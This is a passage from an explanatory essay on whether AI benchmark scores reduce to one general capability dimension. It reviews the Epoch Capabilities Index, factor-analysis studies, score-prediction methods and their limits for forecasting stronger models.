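A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get half marks. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 120 would score 12 per cent, one at 140 would score 50, one at 160 would score 88 and one at 180 would score 98. The same gain in capability adds 38 points in the middle of the curve and only 10 nearer the top. A steeper slope would make the useful range narrower. (On multiple-choice tests the curve starts at the score for guessing, such as 25 per cent, instead of zero.)

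Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once to scores from about 200 models on around 40 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models link those benchmarks. Only the difference C − D affects the prediction, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore had to choose a scale, and set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, with no maximum score.

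A single number fits benchmark scores surprisingly well, although Ho and colleagues themselves call the assumption over-simplified. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), the scores predicted by the index very closely match models' actual scores. In a separate analysis of 15 or 17 benchmarks (it gives both numbers), Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both. The median rank correlation was 0.73, and it was only a little lower for benchmarks in different fields (0.68) than for those in the same field (0.79). Individual benchmarks had a median correlation of 0.90 with the index, but the lowest was 0.46, even though all of them were inputs to the index.

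The index can give a highly specialised model a low value even if the model is excellent in its own field. It gives no value to models with fewer than four benchmark results, and it excludes benchmarks that rank models through head-to-head contests, because the curve needs scores between 0 and 1. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, which makes a model look more capable than it is.

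Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber security to recover some of the detail lost in its general index. A model might score 155 on the general index and 160 on the mathematics index, meaning that it is as good at mathematics as one would expect a stronger model to be. The cyber index uses many benchmarks that the general index leaves out, so someone watching only the general index would miss much of the available evidence about a model's hacking ability.

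### Counts from one to eight

Other researchers have estimated the number of dimensions from the scores instead of fixing it in advance. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models, mostly from the GPT-3 generation, on 27 tasks from HELM, a public test collection. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Together these accounted for 82 per cent of the variance. The fit was poor by the usual statistics, as expected with so few models, but a second analysis using a method better suited to small samples also produced three similar factors.

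These factors overlapped, since models that were good at comprehension tended to be good at reasoning too (the correlation was 0.51). But models trained to follow instructions were better at reasoning and worse at language modelling.

*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) found only one factor in the scores of 1,232 models on Hugging Face's public Open LLM Leaderboard. It explained 85 per cent of the variance. Parallel analysis suggested a second factor, but Ilić discarded it because it correlated with the first at 0.8 and raised the variance explained only to 87 per cent. However, the tests were rather alike. After Ilić dropped those on which too many models did no better than guessing, 19 of the remaining 22 were subjects from one multiple-choice exam, MMLU.

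His follow-up with a psychologist, Ilić and Gignac (2024), *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-like Capabilities in Large Language Models*, analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. They expected four separate abilities under a general one, but neither that structure nor a single factor fit the scores. They settled on a general factor that accounted for 66 per cent of the variance and a weaker one that the knowledge and reading tests shared. In people, a general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent. Later papers sometimes attribute the 85 per cent figure to this study, but it comes from Ilić's earlier paper.

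Several studies find that one dimension explains most, but not all, of the variation in benchmark scores. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed 77 models that had not yet been trained to act as assistants. The first component explained nearly 80 per cent of the variance, and the first three explained about 97 per cent. The second component mostly reflected mathematics and coding, and the third coding alone. The study used only eight benchmarks, so there could be at most eight components, and a reduction to three is smaller than the 97 per cent figure suggests.

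*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 75 per cent of the variance in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also reports a general factor, but some pairs of benchmarks still correlated after the researchers controlled for it. For example, models that did better on one test of expert knowledge than the general factor predicted tended to do better than predicted on another.

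When Epoch AI applied principal component analysis to the scores behind its index, the first component explained only about half the variance. The second was barely larger than expected by chance, and the rest looked like noise. Models that scored high on the second component were good at operating a computer and at multi-step tasks, but relatively bad at vision and mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, Anthropic's model, which explains the word "Claudiness" in the title of Epoch's analysis.

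At the other extreme, Maimon and colleagues found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. The factors include reading long documents, following instructions, and social and ethical judgement. They do not claim that eight is the one correct number. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026), the analysis with the most benchmarks, found that two dimensions predicted missing scores best.

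| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 tasks | Factor analysis | Three overlapping factors, 82% of variance |
| Ilić, 2023 | 1,232 | 22 tests | Factor analysis | One factor, 85% |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 tests | Factor analysis | General factor, 66%, and a weaker one for knowledge and reading |
| Ruan and colleagues, 2024 | 77 | 8 | Principal components | First component nearly 80%, first three about 97% |
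| Maimon and colleagues, 2025 | 60 | 44 tasks | Factor analysis | Eight factors |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Those with at least 8 scores | Those from 2023 or later | Principal components, after filling gaps | One component with about half the variance, a second borderline |
| Sha and Zhao, 2026 | 4,576 | 6 | Effective dimensionality | 1.7 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation*, 2026 | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | One factor, 75% |
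| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026 | 84 | 133 | Prediction of hidden scores | Rank 2 |

### Why the counts differ

Some of the disagreement is about how to describe the same pattern. After extracting several factors, researchers usually rotate the axes so that each factor lines up with a recognisable group of tasks. Rotation divides the shared variance among the factors, and can make one strong dimension look like several moderate ones. The 27 tasks in the study by Burnell and colleagues had an average correlation of 0.56, so the first principal component accounts for at least 58 per cent of the variance (1 + 26 × 0.56 = 15.6, out of 27). The study's three factors are therefore compatible with one strong dimension.

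The number of factors also depends on the rule for deciding how many to keep. Maimon and colleagues kept eight, using Kaiser's rule and a target of explaining 85 per cent of the variance. Ilić kept one, overruling a test that suggested two. Neither choice is wrong, but the totals differ partly because the studies used different rules.

The choice of models has a larger effect. If general ability spreads models' scores with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each benchmark adds an independent spread of 10 points, any two benchmarks will correlate at 20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8, as in the earlier example. If researchers instead test only models of similar strength, so that the spread from general ability is 5 points, the correlation falls to 5² / (5² + 10²) = 0.2. With three benchmarks, the first component's share drops from 87 to 47 per cent and the effective dimensionality rises from 1.3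 to 2.8, even though only the selection of models has changed.

Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own correlations. Some of its benchmarks cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Sha and Zhao found an extreme example on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, where a mathematics benchmark and a test of multi-step reasoning correlated at about +0.5 across all 4,576 models but at −0.64 within a selected group of 188. They attribute the reversal to model size, because larger models do better on both tests, which hides the smaller group's trade-off in the full set.

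Their effective dimensionality of 1.7 for the whole leaderboard also leaves out a lot about individual models. The model with the best average over the six benchmarks ranked only 441st in mathematics. So even where scores reduce almost entirely to one or two dimensions, a model's overall rank can be a poor guide to a particular skill.

Estimates also differ because some researchers analyse individual questions and others analyse whole benchmarks. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, has more than 12,000 questions in 14 subjects. Sha and Zhao calculated an effective dimensionality of 6.8 from the individual questions but only 1.1 from the subject averages. Averaging cancels out much of what is peculiar to each question, including luck. Individual questions are also scored only as right or wrong, which Sha and Zhao estimate roughly doubles the apparent number of dimensions. One coding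 benchmark had a raw effective dimensionality of 29, but only eight or nine dimensions could be distinguished from chance.

Averaging scores does not always make them look simpler, though. On a test of how well models call other programs, Sha and Zhao found that the second component accounted for 26 per cent of the variance in category averages, but 5 per cent of the variance in scores on single questions.

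The scale used to report scores can also create dimensions. For example, if two benchmarks follow the ECI formula with a slope of 0.1 and have difficulties of 130 and 170, models with capabilities of 130, 150 and 170 would score 50, 88 and 98 per cent on the easier benchmark and 2, 12 and 50 per cent on the harder one. The first step up in capability adds 38 points on the easier benchmark and 10 on the harder one, while the second adds 10 and 38. If the two scores are plotted against each other, the three models do not lie on a straight line, so principal component analysis would find two dimensions although there is only one ability.

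The remedy is to convert each percentage score s to its logit, log(s / (100 − s)), before the analysis. This straightens the S-curve and makes both steps equal on both benchmarks. Epoch AI did this in its component analysis, and so did Zeng and Papailiopoulos. The conversion also gives much more weight to differences near the ends of the scale, where a rise from 98 to 99 per cent counts as much as one from 50 to 67.

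Finally, most score matrices have many gaps, because no one runs every model on every benchmark. Epoch AI filled them by averaging the results of the five most similar models. This tends to strengthen patterns already visible in the data, and it can hide a model's unusual strength or weakness on a benchmark it wasn't run on.

### Predicting scores that nobody has measured

Zeng and Papailiopoulos treated the gaps as the problem to solve. Developers now report results on 40 or more benchmarks when they release a model, after running many of them repeatedly during development. A single evaluation can cost thousands of dollars and take days. If a few scores determine the rest, much of this testing is unnecessary.

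They began with recent models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and collected every score in the developers' official documents. They then searched the documents of any competing models mentioned there, and repeated this until no new names appeared. Adding results from public leaderboards gave them a table of 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with only 7.6 per cent of the cells filled. They merged near-duplicates, which would have made prediction too easy, and dropped models and benchmarks with few scores. That left 84 models and 133 benchmarks in May 2026, with scores in 2,604 of the 11,172 cells.

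To find the rank, the researchers hid some of the known scores, predicted them using one dimension, then two, then more, and compared the predictions with the hidden values. The error was lowest with two dimensions. Two dimensions also gave the lowest error when the researchers learned the pattern from older models and used it to predict the scores of newer ones.

A second test used blocks of the matrix with no gaps. In every block, two components accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variance. But these blocks are so small that two components would account for a large share of the variance even if the scores were fairly complicated. One block has 13 benchmarks but only six models, which allows at most five components however many abilities the models have. Another has 42 models but only four benchmarks.

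The prediction test is better evidence, but it shows how many dimensions the data can support, which may be fewer than actually exist. Fitting two dimensions to 84 models and 133 benchmarks requires estimating about 430 independent numbers, and fitting five requires more than 1,000. The average benchmark in the matrix has scores from only 20 models. If a real third dimension affected only a handful of benchmarks, including it in the fit could easily make predictions worse, because there would be too few scores to estimate it.

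The first dimension is overall capability. All 133 benchmarks load on it in the same direction, with a test labelled "Safety" among the five weakest. The second dimension separates coding and work with long texts from competition mathematics and web research. In both this analysis and Epoch AI's, several Claude models are at the top of the second dimension and mathematics is at the opposite end. This agreement suggests that the second dimension is more than noise, though the two studies share some data.

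### How accurate the predictions are

For the predictions themselves, Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared 84 combinations of method and scale and chose one that they call BenchPress. It converts percentage scores to logits and rescales each benchmark. It then predicts the score x of model m on benchmark b as a sum:

x = overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)

The offsets measure how far the model and the benchmark are from the overall average. The numbers u₁ and u₂ belong to the model, and v₁ and v₂ to the benchmark. BenchPress chooses them to fit the known scores, with a penalty on large values, then converts the result back to a percentage. The paper describes a model's scores as depending largely on two numbers, but this formula uses three for each model, counting the offset.

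When the researchers hid half of each model's scores, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. That is close to the uncertainty in the scores, since repeating the same test can change a result by 1 to 3 points, and running it with different software can change it by more than 5. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least 5 points, BenchPress ranked them correctly 92 per cent of the time.

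They also asked GPT-5.5 to predict the hidden scores from those of five similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points when it could see the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 points when it could not. The names evidently provide information that the score matrix lacks, although GPT-5.5 may have remembered some of the published results.

Predicting a new model's scores is harder because none of them are in the matrix. The researchers simulated this for 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. For each one, they used only data from earlier models, revealed a few of the new model's scores at random, and predicted the rest. The median error was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

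Those last figures make the predictions look more accurate than they are, because they count each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. If a model has 40 known scores and ten are revealed, the median of all 40 errors is only about the tenth smallest of the errors on the 30 hidden scores. Part of the improvement from one revealed score to ten is therefore automatic. The 4.6 points in the earlier test do not have this problem, because they cover only hidden scores.

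The same caution applies to the paper's best-known result, that five well-chosen benchmarks can predict a model's other scores with a median error of 3.9 points. That median also counts the five known scores as perfect predictions. The researchers chose the five benchmarks from the same matrix they used to measure the error, and they say that anyone with different data should choose again.

### Where the predictions fail

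The median also doesn't show the worst errors, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that a few predictions were far off. The error for the least predictable model was about 40 times that for the most predictable. Scores were harder to predict for weaker models, models without step-by-step reasoning, and models with few known scores. Removing all the models that closely resembled the target model made predictions of the target's scores worse. Using only the oldest third of the models, instead of the middle third, to predict the newest third also made predictions worse.

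Some benchmarks were harder to predict than others, especially those with widely spread scores, results from few models, or no closely correlated benchmark. But removing every other benchmark on the same subject made no detectable difference to how accurately a benchmark's scores could be predicted. Mathematics scores, for example, seem predictable without other mathematics tests, as one would expect if a general dimension explains most of the variation in scores.

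The researchers used these warning signs and the disagreement between prediction methods to estimate which predictions to trust. The median error was 1.8 points for the fifth of predictions rated most trustworthy. A developer could use these estimates to identify tests that are probably safe to skip. The method is less useful for guarding against surprises, because the researchers trained it on errors for models and benchmarks already in the matrix.

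They note that the matrix contains few or no tests of speech, robotics or scientific simulation, and that a third dimension may appear as developers release new models. BenchPress also cannot reliably predict the scores of a model whose pattern of strengths has no close match among earlier models. A model with a sudden spike in one dangerous skill would fit this description, so its other scores would be a poor substitute for testing that skill directly.

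## Does the main dimension reflect one underlying ability, and does it hold for stronger models?

One number per model reproduces most of the differences in benchmark scores, but whether it will continue to depends on why the scores rise and fall together. An aircraft's lift depends on angle of attack because of how air flows over a wing, so engineers can use the same variable for wings that haven't been built yet. Benchmark scores might move together for an equally lasting reason, or only because of how companies currently train their models, and the correlations could look the same in both cases.

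### One ability or many

Epoch AI calls the two possibilities a "deep" world and a "contingent" world. In the deep world, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the contingent world, models have many separate abilities, and working on one doesn't improve the others. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on each one.

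The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go better than any human, could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict the next piece of text in loosely selected web pages, and then overtook specialised programs at one language task after another.

The difference matters most for skills that nobody has tested. In the deep world, a model's general score would be a good guide even to skills that no developer had worked on, while in the contingent world it would be a guide only to skills that developers train for. Progress need not be slower in the contingent world. Epoch AI expects that companies with enough data and computing power could keep raising every benchmark at once, but they would have to pay for each percentage point of improvement.

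Epoch AI treats "Claudiness", the second component in its data, as slight evidence for the contingent reading, because Anthropic's work on coding and multi-step tasks did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would be odd if any improvement spread to every task. But Epoch AI points out that this training may also improve performance on other tasks, so the spending doesn't settle the question.

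Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, looks for company styles in just two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). Across 34 models from ten companies, the two scores correlated at 0.72, and the line that fits them best is:

science score = 0.513 × coding score + 46.4

Google's models averaged 5.5 points above this line and Anthropic's 6.9 points below it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 13.1 points below, while the larger Claude Opus 4.6 was about 3 points above. One would expect such differences if companies can favour one skill over another. However, the scatter is wide enough that a model can be 16 points off the line without being unusual, so even Sonnet 4.6 is within the normal range. A model's position also depends on how it is run. GPT-5.4 moved 7.8 points relative to the line when it used more computation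 per answer. Most of the scores come from the companies themselves, which is another reason for caution.

A more direct test would take an unusual skill that no developer has trained for and check whether scores on it still follow the general dimension. Epoch AI suggests this test but sees two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which skills are unusual for the models. And benchmarks on which the leading models do badly tend to attract attention, which would bias the choice of test.

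### Overlapping skills

Psychologists have argued about the same problem in people for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single general intelligence, g, to explain it. Godfrey Thomson objected in 1916 that if each test draws on a sample of many smaller processes, the samples will overlap, and the overlap alone will make the scores correlate (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*).

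Suppose that a model has 100 small skills, which vary independently and by equal amounts from one model to the next. Each benchmark draws on 80 of them at random, and the score is their sum. Two such benchmarks share 64 skills on average, so their correlation is about:

r = 64 / 80 = 0.8

This correlation is the same as in the earlier example with three benchmarks, so the first component would again account for 87 per cent of the variance, even though these models have no general ability.

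A benchmark that draws on only 10 of the 100 skills would share about 8 with a broad benchmark that draws on 80, and the correlation between them would be 8 / √(10 × 80), or 0.28. If Thomson's argument applies to language models, a general score predicts performance well on broad tasks but poorly on narrow ones.

The overlap between benchmarks could easily be large, because almost all of them require a model to read instructions, keep track of a text and answer in the right form. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the strength of its single factor as a limitation of current testing, because a strong factor suggests that many benchmarks measure much the same thing.

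Krakauer separates the fact that the scores have a large first component from the theory that a single capacity in the mind or the model causes them. People often confuse the two, but Thomson accepted the fact and rejected the theory. For language models, a common design and training objective could amount to a real shared mechanism. Krakauer also lists two less interesting explanations for the large first component: the models learned from much the same text, and later models are better than earlier ones at everything.

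### The effect of release dates

The explanation from release dates is the easiest to check. Suppose that benchmark skills have nothing to do with one another, but developers improve all of them every year. Each score is then the typical level for the model's year plus some independent noise. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the yearly levels, any two skills correlate across all years at:

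r = 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8

Within a single year, the typical level is the same for every model, so only the noise varies and the correlation is zero. Researchers would find a dominant general factor if they analysed many years of models together, but not if they compared only this year's models.

Krakauer looked for this effect in 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, which he grouped into four periods. Within each period, he analysed the models that had scores on four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding.

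| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer thinks companies had all been training larger models on more text, and then began to specialise. But four models are too few to measure how far the factor has weakened. With four models and four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would still explain about 60 per cent of the variance on average. Krakauer calls the result descriptive because his usual test against chance doesn't work with so few models.

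When he added GPQA Diamond as a fifth benchmark, he found a better-supported fall, from 92 per cent in the second period to 77 per cent in the third, with seven models in each. He argues that release dates vary too little within a period to explain this, so the models must have diverged. But the fall could also have happened because the models' scores had less room to differ. The third period lasted only six months, compared with 13 for the second, and average scores rose from 59 to 80 per cent. As in the earlier example with models of similar strength, a narrower range of scores would by itself lower the correlations.

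Krakauer also removed the time trend directly by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date, then analysing how far each score was above or below the line. He used the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks. Release date accounted for 47 to 72 per cent of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. With the trend removed, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent. All ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, averaging 0.71. They would have fallen to zero in the invented example, so something besides release date links the real models' scores across benchmarks.

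Krakauer is less convincing when he concludes that gains in one skill come at the expense of another. After he subtracted the first component from the scores, seven of the ten correlations became negative, and the average correlation was −0.24. But the first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. If five quantities with equal variances always add up to zero, their average correlation has to be −1/4, so the subtraction alone explains the average. It doesn't explain why competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate science, and arithmetic with coding, which may be a real grouping.

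Adjusting for release date gives a similar result in a larger and more recent sample. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a leaderboard on which Artificial Analysis runs every model under the same conditions. In July 2026, 421 entries had enough scores to include, counting each setting of a model separately, and 96 of these had scores on all 12 of the study's benchmarks. In an analysis with three factors, the first accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variance that the benchmarks shared, or 59.6 per cent after adjustment for release date.

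Zhu had decided beforehand that only a drop of at least 15 points would confirm a large date effect, and so reported that the 14.9-point drop did not confirm one. The 0.1-point shortfall hardly matters, because the 95 per cent interval runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point drop. When Zhu counted each model only once, the drop was 24 points. The usual test against chance kept exactly one factor both before and after the adjustment.

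Removing the effect of dates also removes some real differences in ability, because later models are better. The adjusted figures show only whether models that beat their contemporaries at one thing also beat them at others. Both studies find that they do. This is evidence against the general factor being only a time trend, but it doesn't decide between the deep and contingent worlds. In either world, a company with more money and better engineers than its rivals could be ahead of them at everything.

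### The effect of size

Among models that anyone can download, size may play the part that release date plays among commercial ones. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor on the Open LLM Leaderboard is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. By Zhu's account, Kearns removed the effect of size that a scaling law predicts, and the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. (A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to its size, data and computing power.)

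Size is a kind of common cause, since a larger model tends to do better at many things. But size is a developer's choice rather than an ability the model acquires, and two models of the same size can differ a great deal. Kearns therefore built a two-step statistical model in which size affects several separate abilities, and those abilities then affect the scores, with some measurement error. It predicted scores on tasks left out of the fit more accurately than the method of Ruan and colleagues, which extracts principal components without separating out size. Kearns's model also removed the dominant factor.

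This gives some support to the view that models have several abilities that improve together as size increases. If so, a general score would be least reliable for models whose developers improved them by means other than increasing their size, as many now do.

### Do the benchmarks measure different things?

Kearns and Zhu both treat these as questions of construct validity, or whether a test measures what it claims to measure. Four of Zhu's 12 benchmarks are meant to represent paid professional work or multi-step tool use. Zhu tested in two ways whether these "economic" benchmarks measure anything that the general score misses.

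Zhu first tested whether the four benchmarks formed a factor of their own after adjustment for date. They did not, under the rule Zhu had set in advance, so Zhu found a single dimension in this test. Zhu then hid the scores on one economic benchmark and predicted them from the other 11. The plain average of the other scores explained 77.1 per cent of the variance. Three factors explained 80.8 per cent, a statistically significant improvement under the best-fitting linear methods, so extra dimensions were useful for this prediction.

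The two tests set very different standards. With 96 entries, a second factor counted only if its eigenvalue exceeded 1.57, the level that random data reach 5 per cent of the time, and its eigenvalue was 0.91. A small improvement in prediction is much easier to detect. A test that finds only one factor may therefore have missed others that were too small to stand out in a sample of that size.

The result has limits. The advantage of three factors disappeared when Zhu used decision-tree methods, although these predicted less well overall. The three factors also improved predictions for most of the other benchmarks, so the extra information isn't specific to economic work. And the 11 predictors always included the other economic benchmarks, whereas a really new kind of task would have no closely related benchmarks to predict from.

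*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using answers to individual questions by more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. It measured how badly each structure reproduced the correlations between questions, and how well each predicted answers not used to fit it. The second measure is the chance that a structure rated a correct answer as more likely to be correct than a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The table covers four of the six structures.

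| Structure | Error in the correlations | Prediction of unseen answers |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general factor plus an unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The same, but with the benchmark factors allowed to correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The last structure matched the correlations best of the six, but it predicted unseen answers less well than the other three in the table, probably because it was flexible enough to fit chance patterns in the data. The third was the best overall, and it fits the impression from the other studies that a strong general factor exists alongside something specific to each benchmark. But the first structure, which has no general factor, predicted unseen answers as well as the third by this measure, so very different explanations of the scores can predict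 equally well.

Hardy and colleagues also warn that 4,000 leaderboard entries provide far fewer than 4,000 independent pieces of evidence, because many are adjusted, merged or compressed versions of a few original models. The same problem affects the other large studies of that leaderboard.

### Adding people to the scale

All these analyses compare AI models with one another. When researchers added people as test-takers in September 2026, a single dimension no longer fit the scores. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and do little better than chance on graduate-level science, while many models do the opposite, so no single ranking of people and models can match the results on both.

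In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the researchers replaced each model's single capability with a weighted sum of four capabilities, using different weights for each benchmark. They named each of the four after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles | Probably above the average person, below experts |
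| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Chemistry, biology, graduate science, hard mathematics | Above every group of people |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks that a model has to work through | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests of reading and knowledge | Unknown, because no leading model has taken them |

In a weighted sum, a strong ability can make up for a weak one. Prunty and colleagues assumed nearly the opposite when they gave a system's weakest margin the most influence. The researchers also tried a version in which a task requires all its abilities at once, but their calculations did not converge.

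Even the weighted sum needed extra assumptions to produce consistent axes. Only 6 per cent of the matrix was filled, and the average test-taker had about six scores. When the researchers ran the fit repeatedly without further assumptions, the runs split between two sets of axes. The runs still split when they required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything, and committees at least as good as their members. All the runs produced the same four axes only after the researchers added an expectation that each new release in a model family would improve on the last. With three axes and the same assumptions, the runs split again.

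The ten final runs agreed on the axes but not on where people and models fell along them. Four runs put people much lower on the agentic axis than the other six did, and also placed 18 older or smaller models differently. Both versions fit the scores equally well. In the majority version, the best models are just reaching the level of a skilled generalist at long tasks, while in the minority version they will soon have passed every group of people. The versions also differ on whether models have overtaken the average person at abstract puzzles.

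Four axes predicted left-out scores far better than one. Because that comparison included people and the puzzles they find easy, it shows that the number of dimensions depends on who takes the tests. It doesn't show that models alone need four axes. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on how to measure AI progress, similarly argues that a common axis works for people because human brains are fairly similar, and for language models because they are similar to each other. An AI system built on different principles might be as far from the models' common axis as people are.

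### Predicting stronger models

A safety assessor would most like to use the pattern for the next model, which will probably be stronger than any in the data. Developers make a closely related kind of prediction when, to save money, they run a new model on a small part of a benchmark and estimate its score on the whole. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 ways of doing this on 19 benchmarks.

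All the existing methods depended heavily on the new model being similar to earlier ones, and their accuracy fell sharply when it was stronger than those already in the data. None of them then consistently beat the simplest approach, which is to ask the new model a random selection of questions and average its scores. That approach uses no information from earlier models, so the patterns in earlier models' answers no longer reliably helped.

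The researchers then designed a method that uses a correction from statistics. Suppose earlier results suggest a new model will score 70 per cent, both on the whole benchmark and on the 50 questions it has answered. If it gets 80 per cent of those 50 right, this kind of correction raises the estimate for the whole benchmark to about 80. The new method consistently beat the simple average, even for stronger models, but the gains were modest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that benchmark prediction "fails just when it is most needed".

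This is indirect evidence about the general dimension, because the study predicted results within a benchmark from some of its questions. Scores on whole benchmarks are more regular, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos had more success using two dimensions to predict later models' scores from those of earlier models. But their method needed a few of the new model's own scores. In both studies, a little direct testing of the new model improved predictions more than adding data from older models did.

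Other results on newer models are mildly encouraging. Krakauer tracked the weights of the five benchmarks in the first component as he added models in order of release. The biggest change, which he calls the "Great Rotation", came with DeepSeek V3 and turned the component by 6.4 degrees. That angle has a cosine of 0.994, so the old and new general scores would be almost identical. Amin fitted a line between coding and science scores, then checked it on five models released afterwards. All five fell within the predicted range, but that range is about 32 points wide, so the check was easy to pass.

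The benchmarks change along with the models, so it is harder to tell whether a dimension has stayed the same. Suppose that model X scores 90 in coding and 70 in mathematics, and model Y the reverse. With one benchmark of each kind, both average 80. If researchers add two more coding benchmarks with the same results, X averages 85 and Y 75, although neither model has changed. The ECI uses a more careful method than a plain average, but the essay on measuring AI progress argues that the choice of benchmarks could skew it in a similar way. Researchers design new benchmarks to separate the current best models, and since 2024 they have mostly chosen mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning.

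The essay suggests this could partly explain why the ECI has risen faster since 2024, when reasoning models arrived and researchers began to test them on what they were good at. In Epoch AI's fit, the slopes of benchmarks from 2024 onwards are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks, as one would expect if the axis had tilted. The essay calls this evidence far from conclusive, and it is also plausible that capabilities did improve faster, because reasoning models were a real advance.

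Distances along the scale also depend on the ECI's assumption that every benchmark follows an S-curve of the same basic shape. The essay points out that other curves can fit the scores about as well, and that these would keep the models in much the same order but change the gaps between them. Forecasts that extend the scale upwards to predict when models will reach some level depend on those gaps.

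### Prediction without a cause

A summary score can be useful even when nobody knows what it stands for. Psychologists have never agreed on whether human g is a real capacity, yet it predicts school results, job performance and health. Krakauer quotes the view that g is an index, which summarises a system without causing anything in it, just as a stock market index summarises share prices without moving them. The general score for AI models also predicts well, since in Zhu's data a plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77 per cent of the variance in economic scores.

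This reply is convincing for models that resemble those in the data. Someone choosing between two current systems, or deciding which tests to skip, doesn't need to know whether the pattern is deep or contingent. A safety assessor with a new and stronger model is in a harder position, because the index can't be used to predict when the pattern behind it will change. Before 1954, engineers also had a summary that worked for the aircraft they knew, and Phillips's theory of roll coupling showed which new designs it would fail for. None of the statistical models of benchmark scores provides such a theory. If developers change how they build or train their models, the old pattern could break before any of the usual scores revealed it.

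## Can tests at a few points tell us what happens between them?

An aircraft that stalls at 60 knots in level flight can pull 2.78 g at 100 knots and 4.00 g at 120. An engineer who had measured only those two values and joined them with a straight line would predict 3.39 g at 110 knots, close to the true figure of 3.36. This method, called interpolation, works here because lift changes smoothly with speed.

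Smoothness also limits how wrong the engineer can be. For a straight line between two measurements a distance h apart:

error ≤ M·h² / 8

Here M is the fastest rate at which the curve's slope changes between measurements. For the stall curve M is 2/60², so the error can't exceed 0.028 g with measurements 20 knots apart, or 0.007 g, a quarter as much, with measurements 10 knots apart. A few measurements can therefore limit the error at every speed between them, as long as the engineer knows an upper limit on M.

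An equivalent rule for language models would be that a model that passes two tests will also do well on tasks between them. Software engineers had reasons to doubt such a rule long before language models existed.

### Software without continuity

In June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel that advised the US government on computing for its planned missile defence system, which the press called "Star Wars". He explained why in eight short essays, published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

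Parnas writes that the products of traditional engineering "can contain no hidden surprises", because their behaviour follows continuous functions, in which a small change in the input always causes a correspondingly small change in the output. Other devices jump between separate states, but before computers they had so few states that engineers could test every one. A computer's circuits have a vast number of states, but engineers build them from many copies of small parts and can test each kind of part completely.

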